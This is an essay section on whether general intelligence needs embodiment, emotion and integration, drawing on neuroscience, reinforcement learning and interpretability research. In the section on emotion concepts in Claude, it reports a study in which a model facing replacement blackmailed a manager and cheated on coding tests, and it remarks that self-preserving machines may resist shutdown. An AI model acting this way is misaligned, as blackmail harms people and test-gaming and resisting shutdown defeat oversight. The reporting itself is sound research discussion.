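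Software is in some ways a better place for such experiments than a kitchen or a forest. An agent can often restore a program to its earlier state, change one line and run it again with everything else the same. It has less control in a browser. If a page changes after the agent clicks a button, the cause may be the click, another user or an automatic update, and the agent often can't go back and try again. It can still repeat the click at different times, as people do when they face the same uncertainty.

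A system that can intervene won't necessarily do it well. If an agent changes five lines of its program at once and the program then works, it has solved its problem without learning which line mattered. It may also lose what it does learn after the session unless it keeps notes, because its weights usually don't change once it is in use.

The argument about causes therefore supports Ma and Narayanan's view that an intelligent system has to interact with an environment, and that the environment can be digital. It gives a body a special role only where the causes are physical. Experiments on a web server can't show how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. To learn that, a machine without a body needs a good simulation or people's records of real spills.

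## Whether thinking needs emotion

An agent that can run experiments still has to decide which ones are worth running and when to drop one for something more urgent. In people and other animals, emotion drives many of these decisions. A deer that smells a wolf stops grazing, and fear keeps it from starting again while the wolf is near.

"Fear" can mean a feeling or what fear does, such as making a deer stop grazing and attend to a wolf. The embodiment requirement is about what a system can learn and do, so it requires only the effects of fear. Anyone who thinks that a machine must also feel afraid needs a separate argument that nothing could have the same effects without the feeling. Almost all the evidence from patients and machines is about what emotions do.

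### Elliot

In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had been a good husband and father with a responsible job in business. Surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead and the brain tissue it had damaged. Elliot recovered and could still talk, calculate and remember as well as before. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put his savings into bad ventures against his friends' advice, and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again.

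Elliot still scored well above average on intelligence tests. In the laboratory, he could think of sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation and predict the consequences of each. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of good options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio noticed how calmly Elliot described his own ruin. Elliot said that things that used to upset him no longer did.

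The tests Elliot passed closely resemble the battery that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI, so a machine might also do well on such a battery and still be very bad at running a small business for a year. His case doesn't establish that he decided badly because he had lost his emotions, since the surgery may have damaged two separate abilities that depend on neighbouring parts of the brain.

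### Somatic markers

Damasio thought that the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily) explains how in four steps.

1. Something turns out badly, and the person's body reacts. The heart speeds up, the palms sweat or the stomach tightens.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down behind the forehead, stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily reaction.
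3. When the person later considers a similar course of action, this area sets off the reaction again.
4. The reaction marks the option as bad before the person has thought through its consequences. A pleasant reaction marks an option as good in the same way.

The person may notice the reaction as a gut feeling or not notice it at all. Either way, it removes some options early, leaving fewer to reason about. Without it, Elliot would have had to compare every way of sorting the papers on its merits, with no obvious point at which to stop.

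The reaction in the third step doesn't have to take place in the body. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on the subject, the brain more often bypasses the body and recreates only the emotional disposition, through what Damasio called the as-if body loop. This matters for machines because, if the brain can eventually use the markers without the body, people may need bodies to acquire their markers but not to use them. That is the causal reading of the embodiment requirement, not the constitutive one.

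### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game to reproduce Elliot's kind of failure in the laboratory. The player gets a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and makes 100 choices among four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card from decks A and B pays 100 dollars, and every card from C and D pays 50, but some cards also carry a loss. Overall, the player loses 250 dollars for every ten cards from A or B and gains 250 for every ten from C or D (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*).

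The table shows a player's net gain or loss in dollars after drawing the first cards from a single deck, calculated from the card order in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

| Deck | Pay per card | Losses in ten cards | After 4 cards | After 8 cards | After 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Five, from 150 to 350 | 250 | 150 | −250 |
| B | 100 | One of 1,250 | 400 | 800 | −250 |
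| C | 50 | Five of 50 | 150 | 250 | 250 |
| D | 50 | One of 250 | 200 | 400 | 250 |

The bad decks start well. After eight cards from deck B, a player is 800 dollars ahead, and the ninth card takes away 1,250.

Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept going back to the bad ones. In the best-known version, published in 1997, Bechara and his colleagues measured the skin conductance of ten healthy people and six patients as they played. Skin conductance rises with sweating and is a common sign of emotional arousal. Both groups reacted after they won or lost money. The healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before they took a card from a risky deck, but the patients did not.

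The researchers paused the game now and then to ask players what they thought was going on. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and understood them by around the 80th. Their skin had begun to react and their choices had begun to improve before they had the hunch. Three of the ten healthy players chose well without ever understanding the game, and three of the six patients chose badly even though they understood it.

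### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players had chosen well before they knew what they were doing. The original questions were very open, and people often leave things out when they answer such questions. Maia and McClelland instead asked 20 students to rate each deck and to estimate what it paid, how many losses to expect in ten cards, and how large an average loss would be. From these answers they calculated what each student should expect to win per card. For example, someone who says that a deck pays 100 dollars and has five losses in ten cards, averaging 250 dollars each, should expect

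$$100 - \frac{5}{10} \times 250 = -25$$

dollars a card, which is exactly right for deck A.

Maia and McClelland also judged choices more fairly, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that student best up to then. The bad decks start well, so a player who prefers them early on is responding sensibly to the results so far. When first asked, after 20 cards, most students could already identify one of the two best-paying decks as the best. Almost everyone who chose well also knew which decks were good, and students generally knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. When Maia and McClelland asked another 20 students the original questions, they got much the same results as Bechara's team, so their different findings probably came from the different questions.

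Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns an emotional signal that helps people act on what they know, and doesn't depend on what players consciously know. The patients who understood the game and still lost apparently lacked that signal. Maia and McClelland hadn't tested patients or measured skin conductance.

This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the hypothesis depend heavily on the patients, whose results have another explanation. The bad decks pay well at first, so players must learn to prefer them and then unlearn that preference, and the patients may have had trouble only with the unlearning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well. Patients with the same kind of damage then did as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues have answered explanations of this kind by arguing that the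 signal to stop choosing a deck is itself emotional. Perhaps it is, but if every signal that makes someone stop counts as a somatic marker, the hypothesis becomes hard to tell apart from the claim that people learn from their losses.

The skin-conductance finding has also been hard to repeat. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) asked players after every ten cards what they knew. The players did well and typically began to show some knowledge around the 20th card, but their skin reactions before a choice didn't distinguish good decks from bad at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several more tests, using a game whose odds changed during play, that didn't support the hypothesis either. However, *Performance Under Stress* cautions that Maia and McClelland's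 method of asking people about the decks so often may make them reason more than they otherwise would.

People with spinal cord damage at the neck get much less feedback from their bodies than other people. In 2001 Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll gave the gambling task to a group of them and found that they played as well as healthy people. Their brains still receive signals through the bloodstream and through nerves that bypass the spinal cord, and may also use the as-if loop. The paralysed physicist can therefore expect to keep her judgement, but the result doesn't show that she could have developed it without a body.

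Emotional reactions can also lead people to make bad decisions. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Bechara and Damasio, gave people 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss. A win paid $2.50, so each dollar bet returned $1.25 on average, and the best strategy was always to bet. Healthy people bet 58 per cent of the time and were less likely to bet after a loss. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet 84 per cent of the time and finished with more money.

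Elliot and the other patients are good evidence that people depend on the brain areas involved in emotion to make everyday decisions. There is much weaker evidence that those areas work by producing bodily reactions, which is the claim that would most help the case for the embodiment requirement.

### Why an agent needs interruptions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a more general argument that doesn't rely on evidence about brains. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected that computers don't think as people do, because human thinking is closely tied to emotion and serves many motives at once. Simon replied in 1967 in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*.

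Simon considered a thinker that has several goals but does roughly one thing at a time. It could take up its goals in turn if it had rules for when to stop working on each, for example when it has reached the goal or come close enough, run out of time, or failed too often. These rules are enough if everything can wait its turn, but if a need can become urgent at any moment, the thinker also needs a process that watches for anything urgent and can suspend its current work. Simon listed three sources of interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety. He thought that emotion in people was closely tied to this interrupt system.

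The argument is convincing, and it also applies to agents without living bodies. Any agent with several goals and limited time has the problem. For example, a program that manages a company's orders must drop its monthly report when the payment system fails. Adding computers doesn't remove the problem. One copy of the program can watch for trouble while another writes the report, but if they share a bank account or a robot arm, something must still decide which copy uses it.

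Computers have had interrupts since the 1950s, and the software around a language model can check for new messages between the model's steps. Deciding what should interrupt the agent is harder. If engineers write the list in advance, the agent will ignore any emergency they didn't think of, and if they make the list too broad, it will be interrupted too often to finish its work. Simon expected people to learn from experience which events should interrupt them. For example, a child who has touched a hot stove pulls back from the next one. A general agent would also need to learn this from experience, because an unfamiliar situation may be dangerous in ways that nobody has listed.

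### Rewards from bodily needs

Hunger interrupts an animal, but it also changes what the animal finds rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that lead to high rewards, which are numbers that its designers usually supply. Keramati and Gutkin derive the reward from homeostasis instead. Each quantity the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point $h_i^*$ and a present level $h_{i,t}$. The animal's drive is a measure of how far all these levels are from their set points:

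$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_i \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

The numbers *m* and *n* determine how steeply the drive rises as a level moves away from its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose *n* is 4, *m* is 2, a meal adds two units of food, and a drink adds two units of water.

| State before | Action | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
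|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short of food | Eat | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 units short of food | Eat | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing short | Eat | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 short of food, 4 short of water | Eat | 18.36 | 16.03 | 2.33 |
| 3 short of food, 4 short of water | Drink | 18.36 | 9.85 | 8.51 |

The same meal is worth 8 to a hungry animal and −4 to a full one. If the hungry animal is also very thirsty, the meal's value falls to 2.33 and the animal drinks first. The formula re-ranks the animal's needs as its state changes, without a separate rule for each case.

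If reward is a reduction in drive, seeking it keeps an animal safe only if the animal values early rewards more than late ones. If it counted all rewards equally, its total would depend only on its drive at the start and at the end, so a week in which it nearly starved and then recovered would earn the same total as a week of regular meals. Keramati and Gutkin prove that once the animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps it closest to its set points.

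The theory also covers needs that have not arisen yet. Alcohol lowers an animal's temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, they received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents that followed the formula learned to do the same.

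Those simulated agents had no biological bodies, and the formula works equally well for battery charge or memory use. The theory explains well how a body's needs can become motives, but it doesn't show that such needs require a body.

### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots that must look after themselves. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, they recommended soft materials full of sensors, which can tear or overheat and register the damage. Such a machine would have something at stake in what it did. They suggested that it might acquire its own motives and a way of judging its behaviour that resembles feeling. Fellous and colleagues similarly suggest that sensors for painful and pleasurable stimuli could be the basis of artificial emotions.

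It is unclear what a robot that can really be harmed would learn that a simulated one would not, since the learning algorithm receives numbers in either case. A physical body does protect against false readings, because a robot that tampers with its battery reading will still run out of power. This protection is imperfect even in animals. Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates a food's benefit partly from its taste, and they use this to explain why very tasty food leads to overeating. Real harm also makes learning by trial and error harder, since a robot wrecked by driving off a roof cannot try again.

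Having something at stake is also not enough to make a machine's intelligence general. A robot built to keep itself charged and undamaged has a reason to learn where the sockets and stairs are, but not to learn chemistry. Curiosity and the wish for approval lead people to learn much more than hunger does. These motives may have evolved because they helped our ancestors survive, but an engineer could reward a machine for finding things out without first making it fragile. Self-preservation also has a practical drawback, because a machine with something to lose has a reason to resist being switched off.

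### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, discussed a patient much like Elliot in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that emotion might be for people what a value function is for a machine. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state *s* is the total reward an agent can expect from there on:

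$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s\,\right]$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for anything else. If it carelessly loses its queen on move 12, it gets no penalty, because the game isn't over. But its chance of winning has fallen sharply, and a good value function's estimate drops immediately, so the program can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. Sutskever pointed out that human emotions are fairly simple yet useful in a great many situations, although some, such as hunger, serve us less well now that food is plentiful.

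The comparison fits the original gambling experiment well. The patients' skin reacted when they won or lost, so they registered the reward, but it did not react before a risky choice, when a value function would have signalled the danger. Doubts about the experiment also apply to the comparison. Fellows and Farah's result suggests that the patients could form expectations of reward but had trouble revising them.

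A reward signal serves only some of the functions of emotion. It indicates how well an agent has just done, and the agent needs a value function to apply this to future choices. To shift its priorities as its condition changes, the agent needs something like the drive formula, or a value function that takes its condition as an input. To be interruptible, it needs a process that monitors for changes while it is busy. Engineers have built versions of all of these. Emotions also seem to change how an animal thinks, for instance by narrowing its attention when it is afraid. Brains do some of this through neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust many circuits at once.

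A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so any sense it has of which options are good or bad must already be in the network or come from the text it is processing.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model built by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the network's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left a vector, a list of numbers that describes how the activity differs when the text involves that emotion. They could then measure how closely the activity on new text matched the vector, or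 add the vector to the activity while the model was working, which researchers call steering.

The vectors respond to more than the tone of the text. In one test, a cheerful user reports taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the match with the "terrified" vector increased, though the user sounded just as cheerful.

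Steering changed what the model did. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns that a company is about to replace it and that the manager responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one too often recognised the scenario as a test. The early version blackmailed the manager in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. In another experiment, the model had to write programs to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and in about 70 per cent when they strengthened it. In at least one of these runs, the model cheated though its writing showed no sign of desperation.

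These large effects show that states related to emotion can influence a language model's choices, but not that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in the model. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for itself, the user and characters in a story. It may not need a lasting state, because it can use earlier text whenever it produces a new word. An alarming message on the first page can still affect its choices on the tenth, as long as the message remains in the text available to it.

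Part of the evidence may also be weaker than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried a similar test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in a story that never named it. For example, a story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife contains many words that often appear near "desperate". The test used new stories because Anthropic hasn't released the originals. The result weakens the case that Claude's vectors represent anything richer than word associations, but it doesn't affect the steering results.

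The experiments were not designed to test whether these states help the model think, which is the question that matters for the embodiment requirement. Most of them measured preferences and misbehaviour, and in those on blackmail and cheating, less desperation led to better conduct. One observation does resemble the limited time Simon described. During a long programming session, the match with "desperate" rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The rise might have helped the model set priorities, or it might only reflect how people write when they are running late.

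Researchers could test this by suppressing all the emotion vectors at once and giving the model a long job with several competing deadlines. The job shouldn't depend on understanding other people's feelings, since suppressing the vectors might also impair that understanding. If the model then got stuck on minor choices, such as how to sort files, it would have the same problem as Elliot.

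## Whether the parts must be integrated, or computation is enough

Hunger, fear and the smell of food affect one another as well as what an animal does. The embodiment requirement depends on such connections between senses, emotions and movement.

Parts of a system are integrated if they continuously change how one another work. In a modular system, each part finishes its job and passes on the result. For example, a payroll program gets an employee's hours from a timekeeping program and calculates the pay. The hours change the amount but not how the payroll program calculates it, and the payroll program doesn't affect how the timekeeping program measures hours.

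An integrated sense of smell would work roughly like this:

$$y_t = f(s_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = g(h_t, y_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the scent at time *t*, $y_t$ is the signal sent to the rest of the brain, and $h_t$ is the animal's internal state, such as how hungry or alarmed it is. The state changes how the animal processes the scent, and the resulting signal changes the state. In a modular system, *f* would depend on the scent alone.

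A computer can calculate both functions, so integration in this sense is a way of organising computation, not an alternative to it. Most of the dispute is about whether this organisation will emerge as engineers train larger systems or must be built in. A few writers go further and argue that organisms do something no computer program can.

### A hungry mouse and a predator

Suppose a mouse that hasn't eaten for a day is looking for seeds when it smells a mountain lion. Fasting has already made certain cells in its hypothalamus more active. According to *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, activity in these cells makes mice less anxious and more willing to take risks. It also affects the release of dopamine, a neuromodulator.

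The smell therefore reaches a brain that hunger has already changed. *The Grueneberg ganglion controls odor-driven food choices in mice under threat* reports that when fasting mice smelled mountain lion urine on food they couldn't reach, they cautiously assessed the risk instead of freezing. When a mouse stretches forward to sniff or stops to listen, it changes what it can smell and hear, which affects how alarmed it becomes. If it runs away, it uses energy and will be hungrier the next time it smells food.

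Fear can also override hunger. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026) taught fasted mice to expect danger. Activating another group of cells in the hypothalamus that help control feeding made the mice eat less while they were under threat.

Engineers could build a modular version by giving a central planner one number for hunger and another for danger. This would work if the planner only had to choose between eating and fleeing. It would work less well if hunger also had to change what the animal notices, because the smell module would have already processed the smells before the planner compared the numbers. Fellous and colleagues think neuromodulation will be crucial for coordinated behaviour in artificial agents, because it can adjust many circuits together, sometimes before an expected change in the surroundings.

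### How fast a brain computes

If animals were better than machines only because their brains compute faster, faster chips would solve the problem. In 1998 Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. He started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. This gives

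$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

instructions per second.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. One method starts with the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, which he put at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations per second at under 10 per cent.

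Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Since 2024 companies have run clusters of 100,000 such chips, which reach about 10²⁰ operations per second. Total computation is no longer an obvious obstacle either. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 10²⁴ in 30 years. Training the largest language models has taken more than ten times as many.

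Unless the true figure is near the top of Carlsmith's range, then, speed is not what prevents engineers from building a machine with a person's general abilities. Speed is even less likely to be the obstacle to building an artificial mouse, since a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. These comparisons use peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, but the margin for a mouse is very large. The real obstacle could be a lack of integration, but it could also be poor learning methods or the wrong training data.

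Bakshi argues that scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence on any hardware. He lists 23 requirements at several levels of description, including computation, evolution, law and economics. Bakshi holds that no level can be reduced to another, so progress at one is not in itself progress at the others. But a single process can produce changes at several levels. For example, every payment is a physical event, even though money can't be reduced to physics. Training a network might similarly give it abilities that can only be described in legal or economic terms.

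### What a worm's wiring diagram leaves out

In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The worm has still not been easy to simulate, which suggests that the behaviour of a nervous system depends on more than its connections.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated the worm's neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs in the head. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses, the contacts shown in the diagram. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of one such system, in which neurons release small molecules called neuropeptides that act on other neurons without a synapse. This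 network is dense, and researchers have hardly studied several of its hub neurons.

Worms avoid copper more strongly when food is present. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* attributes this partly to dopamine, which makes a neuron that detects harmful chemicals more sensitive. The neurons that release dopamine don't form synapses with that neuron, so the diagram of the worm's synapses doesn't show the connection.

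The worm makes the same kind of trade-off as the mouse. To reach food, it may have to cross a barrier of concentrated solution that could dry it out. *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that a well-fed worm has high levels of the chemical tyramine, which makes it more likely to avoid the barrier. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* describes how a gut infection can override the effect of hunger. Integrating senses, bodily needs and movements therefore doesn't take much computing power, since the worm does it with 302 neurons.

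In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated the worm with a body, combining a model of its neurons with simulated muscles and fluid. Their worm zigzagged towards food much as real ones do. The diagram doesn't include the strengths of the connections, so they had to adjust these to fit recordings of real worms. No simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does.

### Simulated flies

The fruit fly is a harder case, with roughly 160,000 neurons in its brain and nerve cord. Two wiring diagrams now cover the brain and nerve cord together, one from a female and one from a male. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who objected that any random network connected to the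 body in this way might have made it walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They linked the body's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies. The simulated animal walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the result is not evidence of how either animal works, because the added network had done all the learning.

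In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made a simulated fly navigate without training it. They simulated the female fly's nervous system with settings from an earlier model and placed it in a simulated body. The fly found 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of arenas with walls, but only 18 per cent when the researchers shuffled the connections. This seemed to show that the real wiring could produce navigation.

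In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the simulation and traced the navigation to a rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand. The rule slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, so the fly turns that way. The network affects this steering only through a single number, which sets how strongly the rule acts. The table shows how many of the 32 sources each version of the fly reached on average.

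| Network | Original | Rebuilt | Rebuilt, number fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning area disabled | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| None (random walk) | 2.20 | 1.9 | |

The damaged networks navigated about as well as the intact one with the number fixed. Even the intact network did no better than a random walk when the rule was switched off. These results are strong evidence that the navigation came from the rule, although the rebuilt fly scored lower than the original and Muñoz Arias had to guess some details of the design.

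Muñoz Arias also tested what the wiring of both flies could do by itself. The wiring extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted pushes on a leg joint. The leg reflex worked in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors, so it depends little on how the body produces force. But the six legs never coordinated, and the fly tipped over. In the air, it tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. The fly walked and flew steadily only with engineered controllers, though the wiring could provide the signal to turn.

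Someone who thinks integration is essential might expect this failure, because the diagrams leave out neuromodulators and the simulated parts worked separately but not together. But it could also have happened because the diagrams leave out the exact strengths of the connections, because they leave out most of the direct electrical links between neurons, or because the simulated body behaves differently from a real one.

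Minnick and colleagues found signs that a neuron's effect can depend on what the rest of the network is doing. One neuron that turns a walking fly increased the activity of the leg neurons on its own side when the rest of the network was silent. When every neuron received random background input, the turning neuron reduced that activity, as it appears to do in real flies, but the reduction fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

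Flies are not thoroughly integrated, either. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, a map of the female fly's neural connections shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea of central control.

### The bitter lesson

In Brunton and colleagues' experiment, training produced coordinated walking even though the nervous system and the body came from different animals. Supporters of computation think training could produce integration too. The best-known statement of their general approach is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers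 got faster, programs that relied on search and learning overtook the hand-built ones. He concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure itself.

The following year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve predictably with more computation. If engineers use ten times as much and divide it well between a larger model and more training, the average of −log *p*, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, falls by about 11 per cent. The rule doesn't cover whether the parts of the network become more integrated as the error falls.

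Sutton's lesson is compatible with the view that general intelligence needs integration. It implies only that a learning algorithm will probably find a better way to integrate the parts than an engineer would. This requires connections through which the network's parts can influence one another, and training that rewards the network for using them. A model trained only on text has no hunger, so its training doesn't reward it for learning how hunger should change what it attends to. An agent rewarded for keeping its own energy level steady, like those Keramati and Gutkin simulated, would gain reward by learning this.

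Sutton himself doesn't think language models are the way forward. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised them for lacking real goals and not learning from continuing experience. Some built-in structure has also been useful. For years, the best image-recognition networks were designed to recognise an object easily anywhere in a picture, so they didn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

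### A workspace that nobody designed

There is now some evidence that training can organise a network in ways its designers didn't plan. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for a structure that neuroscientists had proposed for the brain. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's specialised processes run separately and without our awareness, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it.

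A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to this list would affect the model's output, averaged over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer ℓ for token *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. From this average, the researchers could work out which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later. They called the collection of these patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity.

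In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The single change affected several kinds of reasoning but not the routine skill of continuing a text. Similarly, when the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

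In another experiment, the model was given a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the pattern for France from the early part of the workspace made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. It could still name France when that was the right answer. The model therefore needed the pattern to avoid giving the obvious answer.

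Many circuits can read the same information without being integrated, because modules could use a shared workspace merely to pass on finished results. The experiment with France is somewhat stronger evidence of integration, since one pattern changed whether the model carried out an action it would otherwise have tended to take. But influence runs mostly from earlier layers to later ones, and the results of the last layers can reach the first ones only through the words the model has already written. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model has no clearly separate input processors and none of the recurrent loops through which a brain's workspace sends information back.

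Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark. They helped develop the version of the theory that inspired it, so they have a stake in the result. They are impressed that the structure arose without anyone training the model to have it. They suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for flexible thinking. They also point out that Claude has no body that could signal pleasure or pain and no lasting memory of events.

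The workspace would count as the kind of integration animals have only if a lasting internal state changed how the system perceived things, and those perceptions changed the state in turn, while the system was acting. Researchers could test whether a robot with a camera and a battery depends on such integration by blocking the exchange between its vision and its energy monitoring without damaging either. If the robot could still recognise objects and report its charge, but could no longer weigh an urgent errand against the need to recharge, it had depended on integration. If it did as well as before, separate modules were enough for that task.

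### Whether organisms do something no algorithm can

Both sides have so far assumed that a computer could in principle do what an organism does. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman rejected that assumption in their 2022 paper *How Organisms Come to Know the World*.

1. Organisms find new uses for the things around them.
2. Nobody can list every use of a thing in advance, or deduce the new uses from the known ones.
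3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.

Therefore no algorithm can find new uses in the way organisms do.

Organisms clearly find new uses for things. It is plausible that nobody could list every use of an engine block, which can be a paperweight, part of a tractor or something to crack coconuts on. But an animal can find a new use without a complete list, and so can a program, which can try things out and keep what works.

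The claim that algorithms can work only with predefined possibilities is the weakest part of the argument. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The algorithm tested random variations on a real chip and kept the most successful ones. The final circuit depended on some cells that had no wired connection to its output, apparently because of physical effects that nobody had described to the program. Roli and his colleagues could reply that Thompson had chosen the goal, whereas organisms have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive. That difference is real, but it doesn't affect whether an algorithm can find unforeseen ways to reach a goal.

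Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system of brain, body and surroundings, and that mathematics cannot model such a system well enough to predict it. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

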